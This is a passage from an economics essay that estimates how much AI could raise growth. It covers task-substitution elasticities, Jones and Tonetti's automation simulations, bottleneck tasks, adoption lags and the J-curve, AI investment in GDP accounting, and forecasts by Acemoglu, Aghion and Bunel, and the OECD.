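where s is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The improved tasks no longer limit output, which then depends entirely on the others.

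Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all the work people do. That half accounts for a third of national income, so with σ at 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth.

| Share of income that pays for the improved tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
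|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95 percent | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

*(Output after the improvement; today = 1.)*

The size of the gain depends heavily on the elasticity. *The Slow Singularity*, by MBI Deep Dives, quotes an earlier draft that used 0.5 for the same third of the economy and found a gain of 50 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add about four points a year to growth, raising world growth from 3 to 7 percent. At 0.3, the same AI adds less than two points a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones's essay, as published in summer 2026, gives a gain of 19 percent for automating half of the economy's inputs, which matches an elasticity of 0.2.

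The formula also holds output in the remaining tasks fixed, as if the people whose work AI takes over stopped working. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would rise to 1/(1−σ). With σ at 0.3, automating a third of the economy would then raise output by 78 percent instead of 19 percent. Benjamin Jones's calculation for research teams already allows for this movement. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so 19 percent is the better guide to the first few years and 78 percent to the long run.

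### Evidence on the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, based on indirect evidence. They start from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. An analysis that combined many such studies put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.3, while more recent ones give 0.4 to 0.7. Part of this substitution comes from firms giving more tasks to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

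They also point out that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers fell from 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere and a chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If the elasticity were above 1, such a steep fall in the price of computing should have raised that share.

This is good evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it does not show how far below. The share also depends on how many tasks computers do. Since 2000, the price of computing has fallen faster than computers have taken on new tasks. If AI made computers take on new tasks faster than the price fell, the share could rise again at the same low elasticity.

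Other growth models use higher values for the elasticity of substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds values between 0.5 and 0.67 in models of AI-driven growth, and uses 0.61 with a range from 0 to 0.83. Those models take their values from the same kind of capital–labour studies but don't lower them to account for newly automated tasks. At 0.61, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by 89 percent. The uncertainty is even greater for research, where estimates of how easily computing can replace researchers range from not at all to very easily.

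### What automation added in the past

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the car, the transistor and the internet. Charles Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might only keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation contributed to American growth between 1950 and 2023. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself therefore adds nothing to productivity. If a welding robot costs the same per car as a human welder, the carmaker gains nothing on the first day. The gain comes afterwards, because the robot gets better every year and the welder hardly does. Growth in total factor productivity is then

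other improvements + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

where "other improvements" includes the progress that people make at their tasks. For American business as a whole, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and the capital share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti find that other improvements contributed almost nothing, at most −0.1 points. Machines must therefore have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

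This result depends on how many tasks machines had taken over, which no statistics office records. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool first listed at least 100 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

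The result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap in annual improvement between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but that would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time. The February abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the headline gap at 5 points or more in every sector studied, but the March version lowered it to 3.

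Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower, or at least 57 percent lower with an elasticity of 0.1. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have held output down. These estimates assume that inventors would have improved the machines just as quickly with so few uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is unlikely.

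### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, automation leads to more automation. Research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so automating production also makes research cheaper. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks.

In the slow simulation, machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. In the fast simulation, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and comes close to 10 percent by 2040. The acceleration is hyperbolic, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless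 some essential tasks always need people. The model's population also grows by 1 percent a year, so total output grows by about 7 percent in 2030.

The fast simulation assumes that machines everywhere are already improving like computers in 2020, so it starts that year with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice what the United States has actually achieved. Its result for 2030 is better read as growth about ten years after such improvement begins, not as a forecast for 2030.

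Jones and Tonetti label the March version of their paper preliminary. In Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast simulation is 7.3 and then 13 percent, up from 6.1 and 9.6 in the March version, while the slow simulation is hardly changed. Bayesian Investor, a blog that criticises the paper, cites a version with the same 13 percent for 2040 and an elasticity of 0.2. A lower elasticity alone would have slowed growth, so other inputs must have changed too. The contrast between the two simulations is more reliable than the exact figures in either.

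The slow simulation is also close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti calculate a measure of feedback that, like the sum in the network condition, makes growth accelerate without limit when it is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. At 0.95 growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. They also give a simpler approximation:

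feedback ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, the automation rate is 1.7 percent, output grows by 3 percent and σ is 0.3, the result is just under 1. Raising σ to 0.5 brings the result above 1, to 1.3, so even the historical pattern of automation would end in hyperbolic growth.

### Tasks that nobody can automate

Some tasks may always need people. Jones and Tonetti list work that seems safe from automation for at least several decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, incomes never become infinite, even in the fast simulation. Growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at their work. In the slow simulation, the 3 percent makes no visible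 difference for 75 years, because people still do so many other tasks.

The remaining tasks limit output, but the limit is high. If machines became infinitely productive at everything else and all workers moved to the last 3 percent of tasks, output per worker would reach about 18 times its 2023 level, even if people never became more productive. This estimate uses the model's figures for 2023 and sets σ at 0.3. Growth could continue for about 42 years at 7 percent before reaching that limit, but for only 11 years at 30 percent. A permanent weak link would therefore rule out a singularity but still allow several decades of very high growth.

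After that, growth would depend on making people better at the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti assume either a machine or a person does each task, whereas people often use AI as a partner. An electrician with an AI assistant might find faults faster, for example. This could raise the long-run rate above 0.5 percent. But to keep growth at 7 percent, AI would have to make people 7 percent more productive every year at the tasks machines can't take over.

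### The speed of automation

Davidson and colleagues, whose basic network model has no bottlenecks, reply that weak links do not prevent hyperbolic growth if the share of tasks done by people shrinks fast enough. That share must shrink at a rate of at least (1−σ) times the growth rate of AI labour relative to human labour.

This is because people can concentrate on the tasks they still have. If the number of those tasks halves, twice as many people can work on each one, and half as many tasks hold back the rest. With σ at 0.5, human work can then support four times as much output, so AI labour can quadruple each time people's share of tasks halves without human work becoming a tighter limit.

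| Growth of AI labour relative to human labour | Required yearly fall in people's share of tasks, σ = 0.3 | The same, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent a year | 1.7 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Doubles every year | 38 percent | 29 percent |
| 3.3-fold every year | 57 percent | 45 percent |

The first row roughly matches the historical rate of automation, and the last matches the recent growth of AI computing capacity. At 57 percent a year, people's share of tasks would fall from 19 to 1 percent in about three and a half years. In hyperbolic growth, the growth of AI labour also accelerates, so the required pace of automation keeps rising. The reply from Davidson and colleagues is mathematically correct, but it requires almost complete automation within a few years, which is far faster than anything in the historical record.

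Very high growth requires much less. If the capital share stayed constant and people improved by 0.5 percent a year, output per worker would grow by 7 percent a year if machines took over a little more than 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That is about two and a half times the historical rate of automation, but Jones and Tonetti measured a rate of 4.2 percent a year in the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. For growth of 30 percent a year, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate.

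Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent growth by 2040, because it predicts that general-purpose robots will arrive around 2030 and do physical work as well as a typical person. It also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI. The objection is sound, since an average over decades can't reveal a change that began in the past few years. It applies best to computer work, where AI has improved fastest. Robots are much further behind, and none of the real-robot tests described earlier showed enough reliability for a whole shift. Self-driving cars show how long the last few percent of automation can take. Robot cars finished a desert race organised by the American defence research agency more than 20 years ago, and people still do most of the driving.

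Bayesian Investor also attributes almost all of the model's slow growth to the low elasticity, which overstates the elasticity's effect. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 has the same effect on growth as automating tasks 1.6 times as fast, and the paper's critics expect automation to speed up by much more than that.

### A fixed list of tasks

In Jones and Tonetti's model, production always needs the same tasks. They treat new technology as a new way of doing an old task, as when farmers went from digging by hand to ploughing with an ox and then with a tractor. Critics reply that an economy can also do without a difficult task. Online banking, for example, removed much of the need for bank clerks to count cash. But Jones and Tonetti could describe this as a new way of handling payments, so the disagreement is partly about labels. They also tried a version of the model in which new goods need new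 tasks, and many of its predictions were the same.

A more serious objection is that inventors choose what to work on. In the model, each new idea improves machines in all tasks at the same rate. Coey argues that companies would instead concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) analyses a version of this argument. When tasks are poor substitutes, companies put more of their capital into the tasks for which they have the least data. Using machines in those tasks produces more data, so the machines catch up and automation spreads fast enough to outweigh Baumol's cost disease.

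This result is theoretical and applies only to tasks in which more use produces useful data. Robots that handle parcels get better with practice because every attempt quickly succeeds or fails. High rewards have worked less well in medicine, where most drugs still fail phase II trials, even though a drug that passes is worth a great deal and companies have spent heavily on choosing better targets.

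Coey also proposes treating AI agents as a third kind of worker, alongside people and machines, whose number grows through investment. This would change little by itself, because the model's machines already include anything that does a task without people. It would matter if AI agents improved or multiplied much faster than ordinary equipment, a case the fast simulation roughly represents. Coey's point about self-improvement is harder to answer, because the model does not distinguish ideas for better AI from ideas for better tractors. The network model does distinguish them, but its basic version has no weak links.

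### Several technologies at once

The gain from improving one technology is larger when others improve too. Suppose, for illustration, that four technologies become infinitely productive at tasks that account for these shares of national income: AI at office work (30 percent), robots at physical work (20 percent), energy technology (5 percent) and medicine (2 percent). The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3.

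| Technology | Gain in output on its own | Gain if the other three came first |
|---|---|---|
| AI for office work | 17 percent | 25 percent |
| Robots | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Energy | 2.2 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Medicine | 0.9 percent | 2.0 percent |

The four separate gains add up to about 30 percent, but together the technologies raise output by 44 percent, which adds about 1.5 points a year to growth over 25 years. If all the people and equipment the technologies replaced could move to the remaining tasks without losing productivity, output would more than triple, adding almost five points a year to growth. Whether the four together could bring very high growth therefore depends largely on which tasks displaced workers move to.

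The remaining 43 percent of the economy would then be the weak link. Eliminating half of that weak link would raise output from 1.44 to 1.93 times its original level, a larger gain than from the first 57 percent. In these models, the largest gains therefore come from the last tasks to be automated.

These technologies can also remove each other's weak links directly. AI models let robots handle unfamiliar objects, robots can carry out the laboratory tests that an AI system proposes, and cheap batteries let robots work longer away from a socket. But drugs, batteries and robots all depend on slow tests, which would remain a weak link. More robots would let laboratories test more batteries at once, but patients in a year-long drug trial would still need the full year of treatment.

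## From invention to measured output: adoption, construction and regulation

Firms may take decades to reorganise around a new machine, even after it can do a task more cheaply than a person. The longer they take, the less the machine adds to annual growth. A 10 percent gain in output that takes 40 years to spread adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth each year.

### Electric motors in factories

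Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. Yet in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power, according to the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

Steam-powered factories ran a whole production line from one huge engine. According to HNN, a history website, their owners stacked several floors around the engine and ran every drive belt at the same speed. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the belts, which changed little. Giving each machine its own motor brought the larger gain, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without stopping the rest.

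Electrifying a factory usually meant constructing a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon a steam factory that still worked. If factories last 40 years and owners electrify only when they rebuild, half of all factories still run on steam after 20 years. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing around 1920 and that the transition ended in the 1940s.

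David (1989) warned against taking the parallel between electricity and computers too literally. AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because most offices already have the computers and internet connections it needs. But firms still have to change how they work. In Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*, the economist Joël Blit contrasts Barnes & Noble, which used the internet to track its stock and help customers find books, with Amazon, which built a new kind of bookselling business around it. Blit expects most of the gains from AI to come from changes like Amazon's, which also require firms to retrain their staff.

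### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation costs money before it brings any in, and national accounts leave out much of this investment. Statisticians add a robot to the capital stock when a company buys it. If employees then spend a year redesigning their work around the robot, their wages count as a cost, but the new methods usually don't count as an asset.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson show in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this omission makes productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI instead of making goods.

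| Period | Goods produced per year | Unmeasured investment | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 0 | $10 million |
| Years 1 to 3 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| From year 4 | $11.2 million | 0 | $11.2 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year, although the workers produce as much value as before. From year 4, measured productivity is 12 percent above its starting point, but by then the firm has invested $3 million in its new methods. If an ordinary investment returns 20 percent a year, half of the $1.2 million gain is the return on that $3 million, and only the other half is a rise in total factor productivity.

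Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investment in research, software and computer hardware would raise American total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The effect of AI was small but growing at the time.

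The J-curve makes weak productivity figures compatible with large gains later, but it doesn't make those gains likely. A firm that wastes its money on AI also has low measured productivity at first.

### Adoption and profits

About 18 percent of American firms were using AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026). The Census Bureau used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, so part of the increase over earlier surveys comes from the broader question. More than 20 percent of firms expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of the note, but the share using it had not risen by March.

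Surveys of executives give much higher figures. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69 percent of businesses used AI. Like McKinsey's survey, this survey probably includes more large firms, and a firm can count as a user even if AI does very little of its work.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adoption among American firms as widespread but shallow. The executives surveyed believed AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they thought. Executives may notice improvements before they appear in sales, or they may overestimate what AI has done. Most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and higher demand, with less from cost cutting.

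National profit figures can't settle this. American corporate profits rose by $206 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after rising by $384 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). These totals combine the companies that sell AI and chips with the companies that buy them. Low profits among the buyers wouldn't prove that AI had failed, since competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers.

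### More code than finished software

Software development is one of the few activities where researchers can trace the gains from AI to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by saved changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative gain reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

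The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. The number of new apps in four major marketplaces rose moderately, and total app use did not rise.

Developers did not receive the tools at random, and some may have adopted them because they were about to start a busy project. That would exaggerate the tools' effect on both coding and releases, but it is less likely to explain why the two effects differ so much.

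Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. In a rough calculation with this value, if writing code accounts for 57 percent of the cost of a release, 2.8 times as much code leads to 30 percent more releases, as in the study. Unlimited free code would raise that increase to only 33 percent. On these assumptions, further gains must come almost entirely from other steps, such as deciding what to build, checking the code and finding users. AI may speed up the checking, but it can't increase the time users have.

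### Power plants, grid connections and permits

New factories, robots and data centres also need buildings, electricity and legal permission. The table gives some recent American examples and the work that AI could speed up.

| Source of delay | Example | Where AI could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | Builders began two nuclear reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, in 2013; they entered service in 2023 and 2024 | Design, scheduling, inspection |
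| Grid connections | Power plants completed in 2023 had typically applied nearly five years earlier | Modelling a new plant's effect on the network |
| Chip factories | TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024 | Factory layout, adjusting machines |
| Environmental permits | Full federal reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018 | Analysing surveys, drafting documents |
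| Product approval | Drug trials usually take longer than all the research before them | Recruiting patients, preparing applications |

Nuclear reactors are an extreme case. Builders can finish a solar farm much sooner, but it also needs a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the wait for a connection was five years, compared with under two years for plants completed in 2008.

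AI could most easily shorten the office work. Suppose a grid connection takes two years of studies and three years of construction. If AI made the studies instantaneous, the wait would fall from five years to three. Applicants would then queue for transformers and construction crews, unless their supply also increased. Robots could eventually help with construction, but they would first have to become reliable enough for building sites.

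Governments can shorten some legal delays without AI. In 2023, for example, Congress set a two-year limit for full environmental reviews. AI might draft such a review in a day, but agencies must still consult the public, courts must still hear any challenges, and opponents can also use AI to write more objections.

China builds factories in about half the time most Western countries take, based on construction times from Denain and Rivière. Since both can buy similar equipment, much of the Western delay probably comes from regulation, experience and the supply of builders. A country with excellent AI could therefore still build slowly.

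The supply of some inputs is already falling behind demand. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but until they do, some of the extra spending on data centres covers the price increases rather than buying more equipment.

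### Data centres in the output figures

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with official figures, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its first estimate was 3.4 percent. A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, since growth was only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

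Business investment contributed heavily to US growth in the third quarter. Spending on information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the first estimate, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But the United States imports much of this equipment. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $700 million on foreign servers, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $700 million, and American output rises by $300 million.

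In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in the third quarter as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the direct net contribution was close to zero. His calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which raises American output because it mostly employs people in the United States. It also includes computers and software unrelated to AI.

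When calculating GDP, statisticians subtract imports of AI equipment only because they have already counted the same machines in investment or inventories, so a figure for imports alone can be misleading. For example, Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate from analysts at the firm Eyler that these imports took about 1.5 points off American growth in the third quarter, and concludes that AI is holding growth back.

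Other estimates are positive, though they cover different periods. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that investment in AI-related technology added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025 (Gulf News, *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds that the boom raised demand substantially in the first three quarters of 2025, but raised output by less after subtracting imported hardware.

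Imports cancel out in world output because one country's imports are another's exports. The IMF cites outside estimates that private investment in AI could exceed $2 trillion worldwide in 2026, or about 1.7 percent of world output. However, investment adds to growth only while it is rising. To add one percentage point to world growth, it would have to increase by about $1.2 trillion in a year, and by about that much again the next year to add another point.

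Completed data centres can keep adding to output by providing services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, if use and prices stayed the same, these services could soon contribute about as much to American output as investment in the centres had by then. But when a business buys AI services, statisticians subtract the purchase from the buyer's contribution to output. Total output rises only if the buyer produces more, or if the people and equipment it no longer needs are put to other productive use.

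### Productivity growth so far

Output per hour of work at American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter alone, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent figure was published before output was revised upward, so statisticians will probably raise it.

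Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but they think large and lasting gains are likely. The IMF suggests that early use of AI may explain part of the improvement. Alex Imas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) that the revised figures available by March 2026 show signs of gains from AI.

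The timing supports Carollo and colleagues on the period as a whole, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. AI could still explain more of the growth since 2025, but a few quarters of volatile figures aren't enough to tell. Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment, so it doesn't isolate total factor productivity. Even if AI had caused the whole 0.7-point improvement and every country had matched it, that would be less than a fifth of the four extra points that very high growth requires.

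The labour share of output in the same business sector fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation would lower the labour share, but so would a rise in profits from other causes.

### What output statistics can miss

To measure real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index, so an error in prices becomes an error in output. In its latest revision, for example, BEA raised its estimate of growth by 0.6 percentage points for spending and 0.9 for real output, so about a third of the upgrade to real growth came from lower estimates of inflation. The new data included a price index for software publishing, according to the Freedom Bunker blog post *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026).

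AI makes price measurement harder because it changes products as well as their prices. Suppose a software company raises a subscription from $100 to $120 and adds an AI assistant. If the assistant is worth $20 to customers, the true price hasn't risen. Statisticians who ignore the assistant would record 20 percent inflation and miss the improvement in the product. Carollo and colleagues think added AI features may account for part of the recent rise in software prices.

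Free services create a different measurement problem. If someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying a translator $50, measured output falls by $50 even though the customer is better off. The total value of such services can be large without changing growth much. If 100 million Americans would each be willing to pay $10 a month for a chatbot they now use free, the value missing from measured output is $12 billion a year, or about 0.04 percent of American output. If the missing value were ten times as large and had built up over four years, counting it would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth.

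BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* describes a working paper that examines whether existing statistics can capture AI, so official statisticians take the problem seriously. But statisticians have always missed some quality improvements and free services, and AI makes measured growth too low only if they now miss more than before. Some errors instead make measured growth too high, as in the later part of the J-curve.

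If statisticians understated growth by four percentage points a year for ten years, they would be missing almost a third of all output by the end of the decade. An error that large is hard to believe, particularly if the growth came from robots, because an economy in which machines build more machines would produce far more steel, electricity and buildings, all of which statisticians can count.

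## Growth projections built up from tasks

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from the tasks that people do now. Economists estimate how many of those tasks AI could do or help with, how often firms would find it profitable, and how much they would save. The result is a rise in total factor productivity:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI is profitable × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

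The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem. If tasks that make up 5 percent of an economy's costs become 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5 percent more with the same resources, whatever the tasks are. The theorem works well for small savings, but it overstates the gains from large ones when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because the tasks that haven't become cheaper limit total output.

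### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known estimate of this kind in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Aghion and Bunel (2024) list his inputs in *AI and Growth*, and they combine as follows:

1. AI could affect tasks that make up 19.9 percent of output.
2. Using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those tasks, or 4.6 percent of output.
3. It would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27 percent.
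4. Labour accounts for 57 percent of their cost, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent.
5. A 15 percent saving on 4.6 percent of output comes to 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's April 2024 draft put the ten-year gain at no more than 0.71 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The version published in 2025 lowered this to 0.66 percent. Acemoglu argues that even these figures may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on the situation, and AI systems may have no objective measure of success to learn from.

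### From 0.07 to 0.68 points a year

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu and get a result almost ten times as large. The table replaces his inputs with theirs one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.7 percent | 0.07 |
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9 percent | 60 percent | 2.1 percent | 0.21 |
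| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23 percent | 50 percent | 4.6 percent | 0.46 |
| Saving in labour cost | 27 percent | 40 percent | 6.8 percent | 0.68 |

The share of exposed tasks makes the largest difference. Acemoglu's figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked whether a language model could greatly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel take theirs from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent is a share of tasks, which they assume is similar to the share of output.

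Both estimates of where AI is profitable start from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that American firms would save money by using it in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel raise it to about 50 percent because they expect costs to fall by 22 percent a year, in line with the recent fall in computing costs. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Some fall in costs is very likely, so 23 percent looks too low for a ten-year forecast, but computer vision may be a poor guide to other uses of AI.

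Acemoglu estimates the saving in labour cost by averaging a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer service workers. Aghion and Bunel add a 55.8 percent gain for programmers, from an experiment that Acemoglu considered too narrow. They also use the 25 percent gain that the customer service workers reached after a few months.

Both papers treat a productivity gain as an equal cost saving. But a worker who produces 40 percent more an hour reduces the labour cost of each unit by only 29 percent. With that correction, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would fall from 0.68 to about 0.49 percentage points a year.

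Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which published value they use for each input. They also compare AI with earlier technologies. Labour productivity grew 1.3 points a year faster during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s than before it, and 0.8 points faster during the American computing boom that began in the mid-1990s. This comparison assumes that each acceleration came entirely from one technology, although other things changed in those years. In both methods, the gain is a level effect.

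### Estimates from banks, universities and international organisations

Other forecasters use different measures of productivity. Labour productivity, or output per worker or per hour, rises by more than total factor productivity because firms also buy more equipment. In the first OECD estimate, *Miracle or Myth* (2024), it rises about 1.5 times as much. At that ratio, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would correspond to about one point of labour productivity.

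In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Kodnani made one of the highest early forecasts, predicting that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points (reported in Korinek, Jones and colleagues, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026).

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, follows Acemoglu's method but measures exposure by job. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half its activities. A chart in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) gives the group's results as a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3 percent by 2055.

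| Forecast | Country | Period | Measure | Points added per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (earlier forecast) | United States | Ten years | Labour productivity | About 1.5 | The ten years begin once adoption is widespread |
| OECD, 2024 (earlier forecast) | United States | Ten years | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 | Gains on individual tasks spread at likely adoption rates |
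| OECD, 2025 | United States and United Kingdom | Ten years | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 | Slow to fast adoption; large finance and technology sectors |
| OECD, 2025 | Italy and Japan | Ten years | Labour productivity | 0.2 to 0.8 | Slow to fast adoption; smaller sectors of this kind |
| OECD economists, 2026 | United States | Ten years | Total factor productivity | Up to 0.9 | Separate gains for 65 industries |
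| Penn Wharton, 2025 | United States | To 2035 | Productivity | 0.1 to 0.2 at its peak | Gradual adoption |

The 2025 OECD figures come from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, and the 2026 figures come from Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*. Since 2024, the OECD economists have raised the top of their range for total factor productivity from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. They expect the largest gains in services that depend on knowledge and the smallest in manual work, and warn that Baumol's cost disease could limit the total gain.

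The Penn Wharton figures need some caution. Apollo Academy's chart gives Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the 0.68 in their paper, so the chart may contain other errors. Korinek and colleagues group Penn Wharton with forecasts of about 1.5 points a year, which is about ten times the annual rate implied by a total gain of 1.5 percent by 2035.

The International Monetary Fund's 0.5-point estimate for 2025 isn't in the table because it measures spending on AI, not what users of AI save.

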